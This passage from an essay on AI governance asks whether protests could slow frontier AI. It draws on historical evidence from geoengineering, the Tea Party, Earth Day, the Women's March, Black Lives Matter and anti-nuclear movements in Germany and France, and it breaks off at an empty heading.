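Harrison's other reply is that AI should not be compared with general-purpose technologies such as the telephone and the internal combustion engine. Individual tinkerers developed those, while a handful of very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison would compare AI with technologies that had similar forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels and genetically modified crops. Governments or companies held back several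 of these despite powerful commercial or strategic interests.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suleyman's history is a good guide to whether people will use AI, but a poorer guide to who will be able to build the most advanced systems. Harrison's comparison is better for the second question, because a few companies with enormous data centers are easier to regulate than thousands of inventors in workshops.

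But the campaigns in Harrison's cases may still have faced weaker opposition than protests against AI would. In the discussion below the essay, Mikhail Samin objected that none of them had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers considered uniquely important for competitiveness. Harrison replied that German energy companies had about €73 billion in extra profits at stake when the country turned against nuclear power, and that Reagan's security advisers had resisted arms control, but he agreed that AI might matter more strategically. Samin's objection is stronger now, because OpenAI and Anthropic, worth about $30 billion and $5 billion when Harrison wrote, have both become far larger.

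Suleyman is also less fatalistic than the slogan about proliferation implies. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, and presents it as a goal. Bhaskar and Suleyman propose a ten-part program that includes social movements "to agitate" and the use of choke points to buy time for regulators. Buying time is the temporary restraint that Harrison defends. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Suleyman said now was the time for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties.

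By late 2026, several heads of AI companies were treating the pace of development as a choice. That weakens the claim that slowing down is impossible, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is likely. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

### Harrison's estimates of influence

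Harrison also estimated the counterfactual influence of past protests, defining "protests" to include public advocacy as well as marches. The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

| Outcome | Level | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to UK emissions targets, 2019 | National | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a solar geoengineering experiment | Single project | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | Regional | 30–50 |
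| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | National | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, an earlier geoengineering experiment | Single project | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | National | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | National | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | National | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's move | International | 5–15 |
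| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons program, late 1960s | National | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | International | 1–10 |

These are rough personal judgements. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, asked experts to point out mistakes, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. At least one mistake remained. Harrison dates the decisive letter against SCoPEx to February 2022, but *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of that campaign, dates it to February 24, 2021. The error doesn't affect the argument, which rests on how soon the cancellation followed, but it reflects how quickly the research was done.

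Harrison also changed the definition of influence after publishing the essay. Jobst Heitzig had pointed out in a comment that Harrison subtracted the probability of each outcome without protests from 100 percent, as if protests had made the outcome certain. If an outcome had a 50 percent chance without protests and a 70 percent chance with them, the original method would give an influence of 50 percentage points, when the correct answer is 20. Harrison accepted the criticism but did not publish separate estimates of the two probabilities, so readers can't check the subtraction.

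Protests can add 70 percentage points to an outcome's probability only if it had at most a 30 percent chance without them. The top of the range for UK climate policy therefore assumes that the 2019 changes probably would not have happened without protest, even though the country's climate policy had been advancing for years. The low estimates for Sweden require almost no assumption about what would have happened without protest.

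A bigger problem is how Harrison chose the cases. Each one involved both protest and some restraint, so the list cannot show how often protests achieve nothing. If protests added 30 points in each of ten successful campaigns and nothing in ninety failed ones, the average effect would be 3 points. One commenter suggested the opposite bias, that people forget early successes because once protesters stop a technology, it soon looks as if it was never viable. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The estimates also come from one person, and Friedman's results on national security officials give little reason to trust anyone's unchecked probabilities.

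The order of the estimates is still informative. Those for international outcomes are among the lowest, probably because each outcome required several governments to act. The estimates are also low for the Kazakh and Swedish cases, the only ones about how many actors would hold a powerful technology. Success in both cases meant fewer nuclear-armed states, so any contribution the protests made was to keeping nuclear capability concentrated.

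### The Harvard experiment

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) is the clearest case of a small campaign stopping a technical project. Its leaders at Harvard, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, wanted to study a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. They planned to release a small amount of material, such as calcium carbonate, from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The first flight, due in June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any material.

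The Harvard team had not consulted the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the area. The Saami Council, which represents them, heard about the flight in February 2021 from the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, two organisations that already opposed geoengineering. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of catastrophic risks, objected to the lack of consultation and asked the project's advisory committee and the Swedish Space Corporation to cancel the flight. Greenpeace Sweden, Friends of the Earth and others had sent a similar letter a few weeks earlier. The scientists had called off the flight by April 1, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

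There is strong evidence that the campaign caused the cancellation, which came only five weeks after the council's letter. The advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it could hold a public engagement process that included Indigenous people. This addressed one of the letter's main complaints, and the Keutsch Group accepted the recommendation in full. Even 60 points, the top of Harrison's range, may be too low for the flight alone.

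It is harder to say what ended the whole project. The team suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch ended the project in March 2024. He told Scientific American, in *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Keith had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, a setback that no one has shown to be related to Sweden. But Frumkin and Peng report in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that Keith said activists and critical press coverage had made it harder to go ahead. The protests probably contributed, though their role is less certain than in 2021. The cause is even less clear for SPICE, the earlier British experiment. Campaigners opposed it too, but its principal scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent application.

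Better consultation might have saved the Swedish flight. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts the flight with an Australian experiment in brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, which went ahead after the local Indigenous organisation consented. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) concludes from SCoPEx that standardised or centralised governance of such research can lessen tensions. The campaign produced no common rules. According to Harrison, universities stopped running such experiments outdoors without a formal moratorium.

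Several features made Harvard's experiment easy to stop. It had no customers and promised no revenue, so cancelling it cost little. Its scientists could turn to other work, and Shaw and Stock confirm in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard has continued its wider geoengineering research. The university had set up an outside committee whose job included listening to objections, and the flight depended on a Swedish partner with its own reputation to consider. Opponents also acted before anyone had spent much on the flight. Indigenous groups have learned from other projects on their land that acting this early is often their only chance to stop a project, because developers later cite the money already spent as a reason to continue.

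A frontier AI company, by contrast, has investors to repay, paying customers and billions of dollars committed to data centers, and it expects a rival to take its place if it stops. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the leading research.

Geoengineering companies have proved harder to stop than Harvard. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets, which had raised only about $750,000, released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico. It stopped work there after the Mexican government said it would ban geoengineering. Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* quotes Gernot Wagner, a former director of Harvard's geoengineering program, as saying that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". By September 2026 another start-up, Stardust,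 had raised $75 million to develop reflective particles (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). There is no evidence that the end of Harvard's experiment, SCoPEx, helped Stardust raise the money. But Stardust hopes to sell to governments, so its opponents may have to persuade governments not to buy.

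## Measured effects of protests on votes, opinion and policy

Harrison's figures for the influence of past protests were one person's judgements. For a few very large American protests, researchers have estimated this influence from data, mostly by comparing places where the weather kept people at home with places where it didn't. These studies measure effects on votes and opinions much better than effects on policy, and none concerns AI.

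### The rainfall method

Towns that hold big protests differ in other ways from towns that don't, so simply comparing them is misleading. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Daniel Hungerman, an economist who has studied the first Earth Day, gave the example of Boulder, Colorado, where one would expect a larger celebration in 1970 than in Gary, Indiana.

Rain provides a natural experiment. It keeps some people away from a protest, and whether it rains on one particular day should have nothing to do with a county's politics, once researchers allow for how often it rains there. If rain affects later votes only by reducing attendance, then:

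votes gained per protester = change in votes caused by rain / change in attendance caused by rain

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies nationwide on April 15, 2009, the day US tax returns were due. The study covered 2,758 counties, of which 588 had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day. It compared rainy and dry counties that had a similar historical chance of rain, and controlled for region, population, income, race and earlier election results.

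Rain reduced attendance by 0.082 percent of a county's population, about half the average turnout. In the 2010 midterm elections to the House of Representatives, it reduced Republican votes by 1.04 percent of the population. The ratio is:

1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7

Madestam and colleagues calculate from unrounded figures that each extra protester brought the Republicans 12.6 extra votes a year and a half later, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably mainly raised Republican turnout.

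The ratio of 12.6 votes per protester applies to people whom rain would have kept at home. If they are more moderate than those who would have come anyway, and better at persuading their neighbours, the average protester added fewer than 12.6 votes. The paper's nationwide estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes is also hard to reconcile with the ratio, because multiplying 12.6 by the number of protesters gives 5.5 to 10.2 million.

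Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 2,758 counties are not independent observations, and a few large storms could produce a striking result by chance. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain from 627 April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on those days can't have affected a rally in 2009, so any apparent effect is due to chance. Only 1 percent of those dates produced an effect on attendance as large as the real one, in either direction. For the Republican vote, 9 percent did, so the voting result is weaker than it appears from the headline statistics. The evidence is stronger for all the outcomes combined, where the figure was 2.9 percent.

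### How one day could matter for years

Lohmann's signaling model doesn't explain the Tea Party results well. When rain keeps a crowd small, politicians can't infer from its size how many people share the protesters' concerns. If they misread it anyway, the mistake should fade as they learn more, but Madestam and colleagues found no sign of that. They think the rallies mattered because people met there, formed local groups and kept organising. Each additional protester in 2009 led to about 0.8 additional protesters at the following year's rallies.

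Opinion changed as well. In October 2010, people in congressional districts that had been dry on the day of the rallies were 5.7 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly (the average was 12 percent) and 4.6 points more likely to feel outraged about the way things were going in the country.

The study with the longest follow-up concerns the first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970. Some 20 to 25 million Americans, about one in ten, took part in teach-ins, litter cleanups, marches and protests. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) used national surveys from 1977 to 1993 to compare places where the weather that day was unusually wet with places where it was unusually dry. People who had been under 20 in 1970 were more opposed to environmental spending if it had rained in their area that day. The effect was modest, at 0.08 standard deviations for each standard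 deviation of rain (about four millimeters). Among adults of all ages, it disappeared when the analysis included more controls.

Hungerman and Moorthy also found that the rainier counties had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s. They ran about 500 placebo tests using rain on other April days. Only 1 to 2.4 percent of these dates gave larger effects on young people's attitudes and congenital abnormalities. The carbon monoxide result was less certain, with 8 percent of placebo dates giving a larger effect, and they found no effect on other pollutants. This makes the birth result harder to explain, because cleaner air is the most obvious way for Earth Day to have improved the health of babies born ten years later.

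There is also little direct evidence that rain reduced participation in Earth Day. The best source from the time is a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, only 48 of whom remembered joining a demonstration in 1970. The estimated effect of rain also depends on which controls the analysis includes. So nobody can calculate Earth Day's effect per participant the way Madestam and colleagues did for the Tea Party.

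The rainfall method measures local effects, so a protest that changed national law without changing local opinion would appear to have failed. Historians credit Earth Day with a role in the passage of the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but those laws applied in wet and dry counties alike, so comparing counties can't detect that role.

### Votes for candidates and votes for parties

The Women's March of January 21, 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, drew more than three million people. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, tried the rainfall method on it and found that rain did not predict attendance. They then used an algorithm to find the best predictor among 50 measures of that day's weather, and it selected temperature. Fewer people marched where the day was unusually warm for January, perhaps because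 the warmth made other outdoor activities more appealing.

Using temperature instead of rain, Larreboure and González estimated that an extra 1 percent of a county's population marching in 2017 raised the vote share of women and ethnic minority candidates by 13 percentage points in the 2018 House elections. Most of the gain went to white women, and Republican and Democratic women benefited about equally. The Democratic Party's total vote share did not change. In a placebo test, temperatures on the same date in 2011 to 2016 predicted neither attendance at the march nor the 2018 results.

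The estimate of 13 is based on votes as a share of votes cast, and the matching Tea Party figure is 18.8. They describe their estimate as remarkably similar to a Tea Party figure of 12.6, but that figure is based on votes as a share of the whole population, including children and people who did not vote.

The switch from rain to temperature also calls for some caution, because an algorithm that searches 50 weather variables will find one that fits, and the explanation for why warmth keeps people from marching came afterwards. Larreboure and González calculated how strongly temperature would have to affect the election directly, rather than through protests, before their results lost statistical significance. For one of their three main outcomes, a direct effect only 18 percent as large as temperature's total effect would be enough.

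A second study of the same march, Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, reached a different conclusion. Moresi compared places by their distance from a march. More conservative women ran in Republican primaries near the marches, but this did not lead to wins. Democratic women ran and won in large numbers regardless of distance. Moresi credits the Democratic Party's coordination of its candidates. The march may have encouraged that coordination nationally, but a comparison of near and far places could not show a national effect.

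Opposition to AI also cuts across party lines, so the Women's March may be a better comparison than the Tea Party. If protests made voters favor candidates in both parties who want to restrain AI, and such candidates were on the ballot, Congress could become more willing to do so without any change in national party totals.

### Backlash

Protests can also put voters off. Klein Teeselink and Melios found in *Weather to protest* that the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 first set off a conservative backlash, then moved voters toward the Democrats. By November, the Democratic vote share was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher in counties with protests than in similar counties without them, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* (2025). The researchers suggest that media coverage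 of violence caused the early backlash, which faded as those images did. If the election had been held in June, the protests might have lowered the Democratic vote share instead.

PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes how researchers traced the shift in opinion with a Gallup panel of 85,106 adults, who answered questions between March and August 2020. Unlike the Tea Party rallies, the Black Lives Matter protests seem to have changed people's views, particularly on racial inequality, more than they changed turnout.

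The rainfall part of the study has a problem, because rain had a statistically significant "effect" on the vote in six of nine placebo periods. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, almost a month before Floyd's death, had nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests. This may be because a wet spring often leads into a wet June, but something else about rainy counties might also have moved their votes. The estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 points comes from a separate analysis that doesn't use rain. It assumes that counties with and without protests would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is hard to verify in a year that also had a pandemic.

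Whether protests gain or lose support seems to depend on whether they are violent. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, found that counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 points in presidential elections. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of violent protests. He estimated that they moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election for Richard Nixon. The estimate for nonviolent protests relies instead on comparing similar counties, some of which may already have been changing.

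Controlled experiments support the distinction between nonviolent and violent protest. Researchers randomly assign people to read about different kinds of protest and then ask how much they support the cause, so differences in support can be attributed to the kind of protest. The meta-analysis *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani et al., 2021) combined 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, and found that nonviolent campaigns won more support than violent ones. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. Journals' preference for strong results could explain that gap, although it disappeared after adjusting for differences between the protests.

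Protests can lose support without being violent. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff showed people accounts of protests for causes such as animal rights and Black Lives Matter. Tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property made people see the protesters as immoral, identify with them less and support the movement less. But the same tactics also attract attention, which a little-known movement may need more than public approval.

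### Radical flanks

Extreme protesters may still help their moderate allies, an outcome called a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. People who read about a group that used radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the contrast made the moderate group seem less radical. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

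There is some evidence of the same effect outside the laboratory. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway, the M25, in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, and to support it more. The study had no comparison group unexposed to the news, so other events that month could have contributed. People who were already warming to climate groups may also have paid more attention to the protests.

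For AI, these results suggest that a group that blockades company offices could make another group lobbying for safety tests look reasonable, though the blockaders would lose some popularity themselves. A group that politely demands a complete halt might not have that effect, since the effect in the experiments came from tactics, not demands. But the studies used well-known causes with established moderate organisations. When most people have not heard of any group in a movement, they may judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

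### How far to trust the numbers

The Tea Party and Women's March studies can be combined into a single estimate of how much an extra protester matters. An extra 1 percent of the population protesting raised the Republican vote share by 18.8 points, with a standard error of 7.9. A cautious version of the Women's March estimate, for women candidates only, is 9.6 points with a standard error of 4.5. The usual method gives each study a weight of one over its squared standard error, so that the more precise study counts for more:

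(18.8/7.9² + 9.6/4.5²) / (1/7.9² + 1/4.5²) ≈ 11.9

The standard error of the combined figure is about 4, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, the average rests on only two studies and is sensitive to which estimates are included. Adding the rainfall estimate for Black Lives Matter, which is 3.3 points with a standard error of 0.6, lowers the average to 3.5 if all three protests had the same true effect, or to about 8 if the effect varied between protests. Leaving it out is defensible because it failed placebo tests. But the estimate is also low because it accounts for neighbouring counties' influence on each other. Without that adjustment, it would be 11.9 points. The other two estimates might also shrink if someone reanalysed them in the same way.

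The average effect may also look too large because studies that found no effect went unpublished. The Tea Party and Women's March results average 12, but if two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the average of all four would be about 6 and no longer clearly different from zero. Researchers also tend to study protests large enough to be famous, which are the most likely to have had an effect.

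The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has made a more basic criticism of the rainfall method, which assumes that rain affects the outcome only through attendance. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon reviewed the many studies that use weather this way and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each is a possible second route from rain to the outcome, and Mellon calculated that many are strong enough to overturn published results.

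The placebo tests address part of this criticism. If rain changed votes by depressing people or damaging crops, for example, rain on other April days should do so too, and in the Tea Party and Earth Day studies it mostly did not. But placebo tests can't rule out other effects that rain has only on protest days. In the week of the Tea Party rallies, local newspapers in rainy areas ran 20 to 25 percent fewer articles mentioning the movement. Rain may also have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who attended, so that fewer of them made friends and came back.

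Madestam and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. As a fallback, they drop the votes-per-protester ratio and look only at the effect of rain, which shows how much a successful day of rallies mattered without attributing all of it to the number of protesters. This is a reasonable way to read the whole literature, because the evidence that large, peaceful protests can affect votes is fairly good, but the estimated number of votes per protester could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

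### From opinion to policy

There is less evidence about whether protests change policy, which is usually what protesters want. The Tea Party study is again the most rigorous. It used scores from the American Conservative Union, a lobby group that rates members of Congress by how often they vote for its position. In 2010, representatives whose districts had been rainy on the day of the rallies scored 3.2 to 4.3 points lower out of 100. The group scored 24 votes that year, so dry weather on the day of the rallies changed about one vote per representative. Madestam and colleagues note that many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless.

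They also found that Democratic representatives were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the election if their district's rally had been dry. This result is less secure because only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the sample retired, so a few decisions made for personal reasons could have changed it substantially.

Studies of policy over longer periods can't use the weather to isolate the effect of protest. In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), the sociologist Marco Giugni compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland between the 1970s and the 1990s. He tracked the amount of protest over time alongside measures of policy such as spending on environmental protection and defense. Protest by itself had little effect. Policy was more likely to change after protest when the movement also had both political allies and public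 support. Peace movements achieved the least, which Giugni attributes partly to how closely governments guard national security.

Giugni's result makes it harder to estimate how much protest itself changes policy. Where a movement has powerful allies and favorable public opinion, policy may be likely to change even without protest, because politicians who agree with most voters already have reason to act. But protest may also have helped create those allies and that favorable opinion, in which case an analysis that treats them as separate causes underestimates the effect of protest.

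Protesters against AI meet only some of these criteria. Most Americans want more regulation, and by late 2026 several heads of AI companies had said they were open to slowing down. But governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, the area where Giugni found movements weakest. Protests for consumer protections or limits on data centers should therefore be more likely to succeed than protests for a cap on the most advanced systems.

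### From votes to the two AI outcomes

A shift of one or two points can decide a close election, but most elections aren't close. A party that takes 1.5 points from its opponent improves its margin by 3 points, so it gains only the seats it would otherwise have lost by less than 3 points. The size of the protest matters too. At the Tea Party's rate of 12.6 votes per protester, a march of 1,000 people would produce 12,600 votes, which is very few in a national election but might be enough to decide a county one.

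Winning seats must then lead to a change in AI policy. The Tea Party's supporters mostly agreed on which party to vote for, and that party shared their aims. If the two main parties have similar AI policies, moving votes from one to the other does not change AI policy.

Common international rules require further steps. Suppose protests raise the chance that a pro-treaty candidate wins the US presidency by 5 percentage points, and that such a president would be 20 points more likely than the alternative to propose a binding treaty on AI. Suppose also that China and the EU would accept the proposal 30 percent of the time. The influence of the protests on the treaty, by this route, is:

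0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003

That is 0.3 percentage points. These numbers are made up, but any chain of uncertain steps shrinks the effect in the same way. The effect would shrink less if protests also affected the later steps, for example by taking place in Europe at the same time, or if the incumbent changed course to avoid losing.

The link between votes and the number of frontier developers is even weaker, because angry voters could elect politicians who raise the cost of data centers or politicians who cap training runs, and those policies have opposite effects on concentration. Votes on individual data centers affect computing power more directly because they don't depend on a national legislature.

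The electoral route is also slow compared with AI development. The Tea Party's gains came 19 months after its rallies. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase almost thirteenfold in that time, before the newly elected legislators have cast any votes.

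## Protests against nuclear power

From the early 1970s, people in most rich democracies protested against nuclear power stations using similar methods: marches, petitions, lawsuits and occupations of building sites. The results varied widely. Denmark never built a nuclear power station, West Germany built about two-thirds of the reactors it had planned before 1986, and France built nearly all of them. These protests make it possible to compare how far success depends on the political system, which the rainfall studies could not do because they compared places within a single country.

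### Four political systems

The best-known attempt is political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which covers France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt split the political opportunity structure into two parts. The first is how easily new demands get into policymaking, which depends on factors such as the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the government. The second is how well the state can carry out a policy once it has chosen one. A centralised government that controls the electricity industry can do this more easily than one that shares power with regions and strong courts.

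Kitschelt expected protesters in open political systems to use normal channels such as hearings and elections. In closed systems, they would resort to confrontation, and some would try to change the political system itself, for example by founding new parties. A state with a strong capacity to act could either adopt reforms or push its nuclear program through. In a weak state, opponents would obstruct the program but be unable to replace it, leading to stalemate.

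The table compares these predictions with two measures of what happened. The delays are Kitschelt's averages, as of 1984, for plants due between 1976 and 1980. The last column comes from Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which counts the reactors that 18 democracies planned but abandoned before the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

| Country | Access for new demands | Capacity to act | Prediction | Delay (months) | Planned reactors abandoned |
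|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Substantial reform | 26 | 7.6% |
| United States | Open | Weak | Stalemate, through normal channels | 86 | 40% |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation, little reform | 16 | 0% |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Stalemate, with confrontation | 56 | 34% |

The delays fit the theory, since the two weak states fell much further behind schedule than the two strong ones. Sweden's policy fits less well. Kitschelt predicted substantial reform there, and after a 1980 referendum parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. But Sweden first completed its program of twelve reactors, and six of them are still running.

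Kitschelt also considered whether governments protect nuclear power when their country's energy industry is too weak to defend its own interests. That could explain the outcomes in France and the United States, but not why West Germany and Sweden, whose energy industries were also fairly weak, retreated from nuclear power while France did not.

Four countries provide limited evidence for a theory with four categories, because each category contains only one case. It's also debatable which category each country belongs in. Kolb scored the openness of political systems from 0 to 12 and gave West Germany, which Kitschelt called closed, the same score as the United States (8). Sweden scored 2, making it nearly as closed as France, which scored 1. Much of the disagreement arises because Kolb treats federalism and strong courts as giving protesters access to the political system, while Kitschelt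 treats them as limits on the state's capacity to act. Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compares three of the same countries, calls the concept of political opportunity structure too simplistic in its existing form.

### Eighteen countries

Kolb's larger sample points to a different main factor, which is how deeply a country's political parties disagreed about nuclear power. This had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the share of planned reactors that the country abandoned, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The correlation was 0.57 for public opposition and 0.11 for the openness of the political system. For the strength of the protests it was 0.34, which was not statistically significant.

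Openness mattered more once a country had started building. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway were still deciding whether to adopt nuclear power when the protests began, and none of them adopted it. Without these four, the correlation for openness rises to 0.51. Kolb argues that a government that has invested little can drop its plans to avoid conflict, while one that has invested heavily will persist unless opponents can obstruct it.

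The finding about political parties is partly circular, because Kolb counts a country as strongly divided if a major party opposed new reactors, and that opposition is already a large step towards abandoning them. Protest may also have caused the divisions. But the result agrees with Giugni's study of later decades, which found that protest achieved little without political allies and public support. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a more recent comparison of European countries, also argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

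Austria shows how much luck can be involved. The country had already finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when the government called a referendum in 1978, expecting to win. Voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, and the plant never opened. Kolb thinks they would have approved it if leading conservatives had not campaigned for a "no".

### West Germany, from Wyhl to the last reactor

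In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest of West Germany. Police cleared them out, but a few days later several thousand people occupied it again. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government and the builder agreed to a moratorium. The utility never built the plant.

The courts helped the protesters. Under German law, a lawsuit against a permit suspended construction unless the licensing authority declared that the public interest required work to continue. The authority did so at Wyhl, arguing that the region would otherwise run short of electricity, but in March 1975 a court in Freiburg rejected that argument and overruled the authority.

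The dispute at Wyhl remained regional, but nuclear power became a national issue in late 1976 at Brokdorf, near Hamburg. Builders moved their equipment in overnight, under police guard, before the authorities announced the permit. Two weeks later, ten thousand people demonstrated there, and some fought the police. In the following months, state branches of both governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, adopted anti-nuclear positions.

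In 1977 judges halted work at four sites. One was Brokdorf, where the judges cited this split among politicians and asked how a court could determine the public interest when politicians contradicted one another about it. Parliament had tightened the law in 1976 to require every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. The law did not say what that meant, so judges had to decide. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* credits the courts and the federal system with enabling German opponents to delay nuclear expansion.

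Lawsuits rarely stopped a plant for good. When Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. The later exception was Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine, which ran only briefly before courts invalidated its construction permit. Brokdorf opened in 1986 and ran for 35 years. Lawsuits did more to hinder plants that were still being planned. Officials spent longer on each permit to make it "court-proof", and the government began to require proof that operators could dispose of their waste. West Germany issued no licences to build reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

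The movement also produced a political party, the Greens, which first competed in state elections in the late 1970s and took votes mainly from the Social Democrats and Free Democrats. According to Kolb, the Greens changed the outcome of several elections within ten months. French ecologists won similar shares of the vote, but France's electoral system gave them less influence.

Reactions to the Chernobyl accident show how much this groundwork mattered. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), compared protests before and after April 1986 in four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, rose more modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Exposure to radiation can't account for this, since in the first weeks it varied more within countries than between them. Officials in the German town of Kehl told children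 not to play on the grass, while the authorities across the Rhine in Strasbourg declared lettuces harmless. West Germans were already campaigning against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. That autumn the Social Democrats called for ending nuclear power within ten years.

Germany's Social Democrats formed a federal government with the Greens in 1998. The coalition negotiated a gradual nuclear phase-out with the utilities and made it law in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Merkel took Germany's oldest reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident, about 250,000 people, by the organisers' count, marched in four German cities. The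 next day the Greens won enough votes to take over the government of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had run since the 1950s. In June parliament voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The government later postponed the last three closures to April 2023 because of an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Without Fukushima, Merkel would probably not have reversed a policy that was only months old. But France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany had a large anti-nuclear party, a majority against nuclear power and a recently dropped phase-out plan, and four decades of protest had contributed to all three. Harrison's estimate that protest added 10 to 30 percentage points to the chance of the phase-out seems reasonable for the 2011 marches but low for the movement as a whole.

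### Why France kept building

The French movement started earlier than the German one and was as strong by Kolb's measure. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the government announced a very ambitious reactor program. About 20,000 people demonstrated in July 1976 at Creys-Malville, the site of an experimental fast breeder reactor (one designed to produce more fuel than it uses). A year later, 40,000 to 60,000 people came. The protest turned violent, and police killed a demonstrator. The French movement never fully recovered, whereas violence at Brokdorf had done the German movement much less harm.

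French opponents went to court as well. Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France, West Germany and the United States. But France had no nuclear energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could challenge little except procedural errors. They sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost nearly every time. In one of the few cases they won, a higher court reversed the ruling within months.

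French opponents also lacked allies. The Socialists were divided over nuclear power, and the main parties argued mostly about who should own the industry and collect the profits. When the Socialists took power in 1981, they cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was fierce, but kept the nuclear program. Entering government eventually worked for opponents in France too, but only against one reactor. In 1997, a coalition that included the French Greens decided to close the troubled and expensive breeder reactor at Creys-Malville.

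### Demand, interest rates and accidents

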